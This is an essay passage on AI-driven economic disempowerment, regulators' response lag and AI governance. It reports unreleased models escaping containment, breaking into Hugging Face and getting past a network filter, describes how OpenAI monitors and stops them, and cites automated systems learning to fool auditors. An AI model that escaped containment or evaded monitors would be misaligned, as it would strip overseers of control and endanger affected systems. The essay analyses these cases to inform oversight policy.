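Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. In the example, the seller would nearly always have time to withdraw its offer before the exchange executed the orders.

A firm that is faster than its rivals by δ would benefit only from news that arrives in the last δ before an auction. If auctions take place every τ, that is a fraction δ/τ of all news. For a lead of 0.1 milliseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, the fraction is one in a thousand. A lead that earned $15 million a year under the old rules would then earn roughly $15,000, which would not pay for a new cable. Even this estimate is too high, because several fast firms that saw the late news would compete on price and push it toward $101, which helps the seller.

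The rule doesn't ban any firm or require any firm to slow down. It also still works if a firm defects, because secretly buying faster equipment gains that firm almost nothing.

### Why the race continues

Budish and two colleagues later obtained nine weeks of message records from the London Stock Exchange, including messages from firms that tried to trade but arrived too late. They found about one race per minute in each of the largest companies' shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up 22% of trading. The average prize was only about £2, but the total came to about $5 billion a year in shares worldwide. An ordinary investor would hardly notice the cost, but the six firms that won 82% of the races had a great deal to lose from reform.

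Exchanges profit from the race too. Those in the United States earn more than $1 billion a year by selling fast connections and data. Budish describes a model in which a single exchange that switched to batch auctions would attract customers and make money. But once its rivals copied it, they would all lose the income from selling speed, and competition would push their trading fees to zero. Exchanges that foresee this may all keep the old system, in effect cooperating to preserve a race among their customers. Budish thinks a regulator might only need to make it worthwhile for one exchange to go first.

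The best real-world evidence comes from an exchange that made the opposite change. In March 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 of the exchange's largest companies with similar ones in South Korea. Trading became more expensive overall, mainly because firms that offered to trade lost more to better-timed orders. Costs rose for the most heavily traded shares and stayed about the same for the least traded. Trading volume also rose, probably because of races, and exchanges earn more when volume rises.

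Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same event. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reports that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, and that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year. Citadel Securities is a large high-frequency trader and has an interest in the answer. It inferred trading costs from price movements over two minutes, whereas Indriawan and colleagues used actual trade prices, which are better evidence of costs. The extra shares on offer may still be a real benefit to investors who place large orders. Both studies had to separate the effects of the change from those of the pandemic, which began at the same time.

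In the United States, Cboe has introduced periodic auctions on one of its exchanges, but they have to share an order book with continuous trading, according to Markets Media's *Cboe Periodic Auctions Go Global*. Their traded value for September 2025 was $81.1 million (Cboe, *Market Metrics That Matter*, 2025), while the whole American share market averaged $1.1 trillion a day that year (Cboe, *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*). Auctions this small do not change the race for speed, because a fast trader can still win it in the ordinary market.

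### What the rest of the economy lacks

Share trading was an unusually easy case for reform. Every order on an exchange passes through that exchange's computers, so the exchange can enforce an auction without inspecting any trader. In most countries, one regulator has authority over all the exchanges. Society would also have lost very little by giving up the extra speed. The reform still mostly failed, because the people who could adopt it were making money from the race for speed.

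The firms in a production web don't have to do business through any one place or institution. A miner and a steelmaker can make a contract wherever they like, and no regulator has authority over both if they are in different countries. Their speed is also useful to customers. A factory that makes desks in half the time may sell them for less, so a rule that slows it down may raise prices, and it rewards any firm that evades it.

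Batch auctions could still help where firms already trade under a common rule. For example, if a river authority sold water rights in a weekly auction, a company would gain no advantage from software that could buy them a second before anyone else, though the richest company could still buy them all.

That would require a government to limit the resources companies may take. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, recommend such caps as part of a broader move away from economic growth as a goal. They argue that an AI system built in an economy that always seeks more will learn to do the same, and they propose replacing optimising with "satisficing", or aiming for enough. A cap on water would directly counter the ending of Critch's story, in which companies use up what people need to survive. But it might intensify competition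 for the remaining supply, so a government would have to reserve a share for households. Satisficing by individual firms has the same weakness as any other voluntary restraint.

### Critch's turn to healthcare

Critch's later remedy tries to give powerful businesses a reason to want people alive. He sets it out in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), which is much gloomier than his earlier writing. He puts the chance that AGI arrives before the end of 2029 at 80%, and gives humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. The other 85% has two parts:

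- 35% for losing control of one of the first AGI systems. Most of this risk (28 percentage points) falls before 2030.
- 50% for gradually handing the economy to machines after people have survived the first danger. He places most of this risk (40 percentage points) between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

The second figure implies that if people get through the arrival of AGI, they have a 77% chance (50 out of 65) of dying out through what he calls industrial dehumanization. He had earlier estimated a risk of 10% or more from racing cultures that give up control of their technology. He presents the new numbers as his own judgement and does not derive them from a model.

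Critch starts by dividing the economy in two. The machine economy contains the industries needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy contains the industries that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. The division depends on who benefits, so a hospital run entirely by software would still belong to the human economy. Critch expects the machine economy to grow until it can sustain itself, and the human economy then to wither.

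He also thinks some people will help bring this about. He uses the word "successionism" for accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some successionists want this outcome, while others care more about their own goals. After conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that 1% to 10% of AI developers feel this way. The sample is informal, but the estimate is relevant to the argument over alignment because a perfectly obedient AI system will help a successionist owner as readily as anyone else.

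Critch wants people to act as a lobby against machines, and calls the aim "regulatory capture on the part of humanity". A healthcare company loses its market if its patients die, so it should support policies that keep them alive. If such companies gain enough from AI over about five years, they could afford to lobby for laws that require human involvement in industry. He also hopes for social movements that celebrate humanity, but thinks products change minds faster than arguments do. He says ChatGPT drew more attention to AI than all earlier policy papers combined.

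Critch chose healthcare partly because a rival country would find it less alarming than most other uses of AI. The United States, for example, would probably worry less if China developed much better medicine than if it developed better weapons or more persuasive entertainment. Developers of healthcare AI also have to work out how a machine can look after people while respecting their consent. Critch has a commercial stake in the strategy, since he co-founded a company that uses AI to gather patients' records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments.

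### Could hospitals hold back the machine economy?

In the comments on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a reader asked how people could keep this political influence if they had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't. People must keep some power over the economy, and he wants to preserve the influence they still have as patients and customers. His strategy therefore has to succeed before the machine economy can run without people.

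Another commenter argued that machines can multiply so quickly that anything specific to humans will soon be tiny in comparison. If a human economy and a machine economy start equal and grow by 3% and 30% a year respectively, the human share falls to about 9% after ten years and below 1% after twenty. Healthcare companies can use AI too, which is why Critch wants them to gain from it early. But they can sell only as much as people, insurers and governments can pay for, while a mine and a machine builder can keep expanding by selling to each other.

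The two economies also depend on each other unequally. Hospitals need electricity and equipment from the machine economy. A mine needs hospitals only while it has human workers, or owners who care about people, so hospitals would eventually have no leverage over it. A company that profits from patients has a reason to keep them alive and able to pay, but not necessarily to keep them in control of anything. Critch's strategy is therefore better suited to preventing extinction than to preserving human influence.

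Another objection was that technology that could replace people throughout industry would probably kill them in some faster way first. Critch agreed that a faster way was more likely for any extinction completed within about a decade, but his forecast extends to 2050. One sceptic later wrote that the post never made a full case for its strategy and probably convinced nobody to adopt it for the right reasons.

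### Limits that firms will want to escape

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the same pressure acts on governments and culture. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems need their work. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers cannot ignore them for long. AI could remove the influence people have through their work without anyone planning it.

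One part of society, such as government, may not be able to fix the problems caused by another, such as the economy. If a government taxes automated firms and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, those people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and compare such governments to states that are funded by oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens.

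They recommend work in four areas:

- **Measuring human influence**, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.
- **Limiting AI influence**, by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation.
- **Strengthening human influence**, through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests at machine speed.
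- **Aligning whole systems**, a research programme on how a society of people and machines could keep serving human interests.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits to be mostly "stopgaps". Each limit means giving up something valuable, and the greater the loss, the more firms gain by evading the limit. Countries that adopt strict limits may also fall behind those that don't. This objection applies strongly to the $60 tax on desks but only weakly to batch auctions, which sacrifice almost nothing. It suggests that governments should begin with human checks that cost little, like the managers who added $2 to the cost of a desk, and defend them before competition makes the extra $2 unaffordable.

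Critch's strategy could supply some of the political support such limits need, since hospitals and schools would have money to lobby for them. Stronger democratic institutions could in turn protect people who aren't profitable to any industry. But Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and their own proposals are mostly directions for research.

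### What workers' share of income can show

The most familiar measure of human influence on production is the share of income that goes to workers. In the United States, pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country.

Pay's share of gross income would fall in the early stages of a production web, but several less worrying changes would also lower it. Gross income includes the money that firms set aside as their equipment wears out. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which 50 is pay and 16 is wear and tear. If firms buy computers that age quickly, and wear and tear rises to 18 while everything else stays the same, income becomes 102 and the pay share falls to 49%. Workers still get the same share of what is left after replacing the equipment. The pay share also doesn't show how much of a fall comes from AI, or who receives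 the profits, which may go partly to workers' pension funds.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share of about 60% that had been stable for over a century. The gap between 60% and one half is not evidence of a sudden decline. Much of it exists because the 60% series counts an estimate of self-employed people's labour income.

Where the output goes would be a clearer sign that a web had stopped serving people. Consumer spending has been fairly stable at around 70% of American GDP. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which households consume 70 and firms invest 30. Years later it produces 400, and households consume 100. People are better off, but their share has fallen from 70% to 25%, and the rest goes into building more machines. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs.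 An ordinary investment boom would look much the same at first, and statisticians could tell the two apart only by tracking whether the new machines eventually made things for households.

| Indicator | What a change might reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | Production needs less human work | Says little about who owns or controls firms |
| Households' share of output | Less of what firms make reaches people | Also falls during an investment boom |
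| Major decisions made mainly by AI | People are losing control of firms | Managers may approve decisions they don't understand |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Trade could continue without people | Totals miss a small but irreversible purchase |

None of these indicators would be enough alone. If workers' share fell while households' share held steady, people would be losing their jobs but still receiving the goods, perhaps as shareholders or through government payments. If both shares fell for years and AI systems made more of the decisions, a government would have good reason to think that production was detaching from people.

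### Do owners, voters and consumers keep their leverage?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is open to doubt because people who lose their jobs may vote to restrict AI, and firms may cut investment when customers have less to spend.

A commenter on Critch's healthtech post argued that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, they still need to agree that the danger is real and agree on what to do about it, and AI could help with both. This is a good reply to Critch's worry about a successionist minority, but it is less reassuring about relative disempowerment, because people who are getting richer may see nothing to oppose.

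Owners have the most direct control, and aligned AI systems would follow their instructions, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. His example is England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners lose influence than that they lose their livelihoods.

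Consumers' leverage depends on how much of the output they buy. In the economy that grew from 100 to 400, a complete household boycott would threaten 70% of final sales at first, but only 25% later. Households would also find it hard to boycott the firms that supply their food and electricity.

People keep their votes when they stop working, and elected governments take great care over pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those governments still need other citizens to work and pay taxes, so pensioners have never had to rely on their votes alone. Many oil states are autocracies, but Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large source of income that needs few workers. This is only a partial test, because Norway's government still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to run its schools, courts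 and army.

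## Can oversight keep up with automated production?

Owners, voters and consumers have to use whatever leverage they keep before the change they object to becomes irreversible. Whether they can depends on the response lag, the time between a change in the regulated process and an institution's correction taking effect. In Critch's Production Web, governments eventually fall behind, but he doesn't calculate how fast the companies would have to grow for that to happen. A short equation gives a rough answer.

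### How much delay a regulator can afford

Let x be the amount by which some process exceeds the level a regulator wants, for example the water that automated factories take beyond a river's safe limit. Left alone, the excess grows at a rate g. The regulator pushes back with strength k, but reacts to the excess it saw a time τ ago:

dx/dt = g·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

If k is smaller than g, the correction is too weak and the excess keeps growing. If k is too large, the regulator keeps cutting after the excess is gone, then sees a shortage and relaxes too far, and each swing is larger than the last. A range of k between these extremes may bring the excess back to zero. The mathematician N. D. Hayes published the exact conditions for equations of this kind in 1950.

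At the top of the range, the swings neither grow nor shrink. Putting a steady oscillation, x = cos ωt, into the equation gives g = k cos ωτ and ω = k sin ωτ. Dividing one by the other gives

tan ωτ = ω/g

For angles below a quarter turn, the tangent is larger than the angle, so ω/g must be larger than ωτ, and so gτ must be below 1. As gτ approaches 1, the top of the range of k that works falls until it meets the bottom, and beyond that point no value works.

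A process that grows at rate g doubles in a time of ln 2/g, so the lag has to be shorter than 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, doubling times. A regulator with a 24-month lag cannot stabilise anything that doubles in less than about 17 months, however strict it is. Its task becomes delicate well before that:

| Doubling time | Strengths that work with a 24-month lag |
|---|---|
| 36 months | 1 to 2.8 times g |
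| 24 months | 1 to 1.7 times g |
| 18 months | 1 to 1.1 times g |
| 12 months | None |

At a doubling time of 18 months, a regulator that aimed for the middle of the range would land outside it if its estimate of g were off by 10%.

The model is linear, so it ignores the shortages of customers, electricity or land that slow real processes even without regulation. Its regulator also treats an old reading as if it were current, whereas a better one would estimate the present level. If a process doubles every six months and the latest figures are 24 months old, the regulator can multiply them by 16. But if the process has doubled every five months, it has grown about 28-fold and the estimate is 43% too low. A regulator can also escape the condition by setting a cap in advance, since it then has nothing to react to. Governments that are too slow can therefore try to shorten the lag, slow the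 process or set limits beforehand.

### Laws, research agents and factories

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, 79 months after the proposal. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028, 87 months after the proposal. A regulator with a 79-month lag could stabilise only a process that took more than about four and a half years to double.

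This comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because a regulator can use existing powers much faster than a parliament can create them. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the US government relied on existing export controls in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. She adds that the administration was restricting and releasing models with few rules and little transparency.

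AI research moves far faster than legislation. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent workdays for every day of human work, where an agent workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's agents also became more reliable between March and October:

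| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. A success rate also cannot double for long, so it doesn't fit the equation, unlike spending on agents, which doubled about once a month between August and October.

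However, adding more agents does not speed up progress proportionally. OpenAI expects the supply of computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to hold research back. The best outside estimate of acceleration comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws partly on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, a regulator that was only just quick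 enough before has to nearly halve its lag.

Physical production is another matter. Concrete has to set, transformers have to arrive, and officials have to grant permits. Even the machine economy imagined by one of Critch's commenters, which grows by 30% a year, is slow beside OpenAI's use of agents:

| Process | Doubling time | Longest lag a regulator could afford |
|---|---|---|
| Economy growing 3% a year | 23 years | 34 years |
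| Machine economy growing 30% a year | 32 months | 46 months |
| Production that doubles every year | 12 months | 17 months |
| Median spending on agents at OpenAI | About 1 month | About 6 weeks |

A government with a 24-month lag could handle the first two. Drexler expects AI to speed up manufacturing enormously, so physical growth may not stay slow. But he adds in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* that fast progress need not come early.

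Slow construction delays damage to land and water more than it delays the loss of human control. A company can hand over purchasing at an existing factory to software without a new building or a permit. In Critch's story, the managers lose their jobs before the robotic facilities spread. Governments might have many years to prevent the physical harm at the end of that story, but much less time before machines take over the decisions that lead to it.

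### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The flash crash, which Critch and Russell use as an example of diffused responsibility, also shows how short a response lag can be. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on it in September 2010. They reconstructed the main events as follows:

1. At 2:32 in the afternoon, in an already nervous market, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of 500 large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and took no account of price.
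2. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began to pass them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.
3. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and others, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange detected that the next trades could push the price too far, and stopped trading for five seconds.
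5. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

The five-second pause helped because it broke the feedback loop and gave buyers, many of them also programs, time to return. It was too short for any person to work out what was going wrong. Human oversight had come earlier, when people decided how large a price movement should stop the market.

The safeguard covered only one exchange's futures. Individual shares kept falling elsewhere, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, some of them at one cent a share. Exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. By June the SEC had approved similar pauses for individual large companies' shares. The SEC took far longer to set up a common record of orders. It adopted the rule in 2012, and brokers began reporting in 2020.

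A trading pause is an easy intervention because the exchange always knows the current price, controls every trade in the contract and does almost no harm by stopping for five seconds. A government that wanted to pause a production web would have none of these advantages unless it created them first.

### Stopping a model at OpenAI

OpenAI has built an emergency stop for its own research because one of its unreleased models escaped from a security test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal service that the model had misused became unstable on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. It did not shut down the container service it used for training until 20 July, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

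The next escape ended much sooner. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network filter and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

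OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current safeguards. Frontier models train without internet access, inside several layers of isolation that its strongest models keep trying to break. A central system called Control Room can stop the output of any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop command in a program. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output stops if the system itself goes down.

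The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the delay. If Control Room had existed in September and the person who saw the alert had decided at once, the run would have stopped after about 18 and a half minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection and acknowledgement. Understanding the problem took longer. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that OpenAI kept suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

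Even so, OpenAI cut its lag from about two weeks to minutes within five months, because it owned the computers, employed the people and could bear the cost. Control Room does not cover the thousands of businesses that use its models in their own operations. After a model's general release, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, on filters that block dangerous requests, and on investigations afterwards.

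It would also be dangerous to copy the rule that everything stops when the control system fails, because essential services can't wait the way a research job can. Suppose an automated company supplies a town's food and the shops hold three days' stock. An investigation as long as OpenAI's, which took 11 days, would leave the town without food for more than a week. A government can stop a service only for as long as people can live without it, so it would need enough stocks, or another supplier, to last as long as a repair might take.

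### Who checks an automated overseer?

Most of the delay in September came before the stop command, and AI could shorten that part for governments too. An AI regulator could read a company's decisions as the company made them, while a human auditor with 100 queries a month would learn of a change weeks later. In a regulatory market, private regulators would have a commercial reason to build such systems, but the systems would not be cheap. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of the price, and a company with thin margins would be tempted to economise on monitoring.

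With an automated overseer, people no longer have to correct each company, but they still have to correct the overseer. The same equation applies, with x now standing for the overseer's errors. If these double every three years, say because the economy slowly drifts away from the conditions engineers designed the overseer for, people with a 24-month lag can keep up. But the companies' software may learn what the overseer misses, as the machines in Christiano's failure story learn to satisfy their auditors. In that case the errors grow as fast as the software learns, and people again have to keep up with the software.

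A second overseer helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two systems each miss 10% of serious problems, both will miss the same problem 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 10% of the time if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots. Drexler recommends varied critics for this reason. Overseers also need reliable evidence. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act, but The Next Web reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives.

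Drexler would use AI to speed up diplomacy as well. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he expects it to search far more options than human planners can, to help interest groups and nations recognise shared interests, and to settle "details too intricate for unaided negotiation". Analysts from every side could use their own AI systems to look for flaws in a draft agreement before anyone signed it. He acknowledges that recognising a shared interest does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

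How much time AI saves in making a treaty depends on which steps it speeds up. Suppose a treaty takes 12 months to draft and 12 months to get through the parties' parliaments. If AI cuts the drafting to a few days, the lag falls from 24 months to about 12, and the fastest process the parties can control doubles in a little over 8 months instead of 17. To go much further, they would have to shorten the approval. Legislators could approve the AI systems' agreement in an afternoon without reviewing it, but the approval period is also when people decide whether they want the treaty.

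People can still govern without approving each decision, just as they govern central banks by setting a target and appointing the officials. To govern an automated overseer this way, they would have to be able to change its target, find out when it is failing and survive switching it off. OpenAI says its people still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. In the first half of 2026, they also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of that supervision will disappear as the agents improve, even if nobody decides to give it up.

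### The appeal to pace AI development

If institutions cannot react faster, governments or companies could slow the process. In the equation, halving the growth rate doubles the longest lag at which a regulator can keep control. If a process doubles every 12 months and the regulator has a 24-month lag, cutting the growth rate by 28% would make control barely possible, with almost no margin for error.

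In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Pachocki. They worry that AI systems will soon design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories don't want a pause but would like the option.

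The signatories explain the difficulty much as Critch does. In the statement, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same dilemma. A neutral body would have to verify that everybody was slowing down together. Critics of a pause have long objected that it would hand the lead to China, which is why the signatories ask for an international effort. But the statement has no timetable, and if the tools take years to build, they may arrive too late to control the acceleration.

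Some of the companies' leaders have since gone further. In September Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a call by Amodei to slow development to let safeguards catch up. According to TechSpot, this helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Critch had suggested in his exchange with Christiano that competition law might keep company boards from agreeing to stay in control, and it has now become an obstacle. A government could remove that obstacle by ordering the slowdown itself or by exempting safety agreements, although an exemption might also protect ordinary collusion.

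Companies do not always agree on when to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were each judging their own safeguards when OpenAI paused part of its training in August. Anthropic had just published a risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held.

The August restrictions also showed how easily limits on one model can shift computing power to others. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, its next model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and on 7 August it required staff to run the model in more secure environments. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to training Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the decline. The chips were valuable, so researchers found other uses for them, which they could do without evading the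 rule. This may have been good for safety if the other models were less dangerous, but it did little to slow research as a whole.

### Would an international halt slow automation?

The international halt that Scher and colleagues propose would partly address this leak, because it would limit training on all large clusters in member states, whatever model the developers intended to train. People who disagree about alignment could support it for other reasons, such as the risk of war or the loss of jobs.

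Opponents of a halt can point out that it would delay the benefits of automated research along with the risks. OpenAI argues that such research could help to solve alignment, protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. Secret projects could also continue during a halt. Gan's model of a pause predicts that they would become more tempting each year, as it became less expensive to match the most advanced systems built before the halt.

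A more basic objection, in the case of the Production Web, is that a halt on training leaves existing models in use. These models can already do much of the work that Critch assigns to his management software, and companies would keep learning how to use them. Chips that could no longer train new models might instead run existing ones for customers. If the pattern at OpenAI held across the industry, a halt could make automation cheaper for several years while preventing more capable systems from arriving.

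Halting advances in AI abilities might still be worthwhile, because people would be regulating systems whose abilities no longer changed, and each year of experience would improve the rules. But a government that wanted to slow the removal of people from production would also have to regulate how AI is used, for instance by requiring human managers or limiting what automated companies may own.

### Limits set in advance

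A preset limit works like the safeguard in Chicago. People decide calmly what should happen at a certain point, and when that point comes, nobody has to start a debate. The design depends on whether the response is immediate. Suppose a river valley can spare 100 million litres of water a day for automated factories. If their meters shut off at the cap, the authority can set it at 100 million. If crossing a threshold only starts a procedure that takes a time τ, the factories continue to grow meanwhile, and the threshold has to be

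100 million × 2^(−τ/T)

where T is the doubling time. With a 24-month procedure and factories that double their use every 12 months, the authority has to start at 25 million litres. If they double every six months, it has to start at about 6 million, when 94% of the water is still free. The authority would be right to act then, but it would have great difficulty convincing anybody.

OpenAI has begun to set limits of this kind for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before they continue it. According to 卜's Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. Another member of staff looks for holes in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. These rules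 make inaction safe, because a run stops if the responsible people are asleep, too busy or divided.

A company that sets its own thresholds also decides whether it has crossed them. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk before the company had adequate controls. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought a model might already have reached that level, which OpenAI did not confirm. Three weeks later the company acted on preliminary evidence about Astra and explained this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The threshold influenced what OpenAI did, but outsiders could not have enforced it.

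On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on these limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This would address the risk from a single overwhelming system, but a production web could still form from thousands of systems below the limit, because its companies only need to be faster and cheaper than human-run firms. A limit aimed at the web would have to cover what the companies do together, such as how much land, water and electricity they take or how much of their output reaches households.

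Drexler's contingency plans for a late pivot to joint defence are less rigid. They save leaders the time needed to work out what to do, but leaders must still notice when to act and decide to do so. Drexler counts on mounting danger to persuade them. An arms race may give such a warning through a frightening crisis, but the Production Web probably would not, since its customers are content until very late. For economic harms, a legislature would do better to attach its plan to a trigger. For example, it could pass a law that reserves water and farmland for people and takes effect automatically if households' share of output falls below 50% for two years running. The trigger would also need the allowance for delay, because waiting for two years of figures already delays action by 24 months.

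Permits are the older way of setting a limit in advance. Under the equation, a slow regulator falls behind because the process grows while the regulator decides. If a company has to wait for approval before it builds, a slow regulator delays the company instead. Most countries already regulate medicines this way. People lose a great deal when approval delays a useful product, and companies will look for a country that decides faster, so governments would have to require approval only for steps that are hard to undo, such as building a plant that draws on a town's only source of water.

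Governments can also postpone rules they have already adopted. The EU had set the date for its high-risk duties two years ahead, which gave companies and officials plenty of time to prepare. The amendment postponing the duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply.
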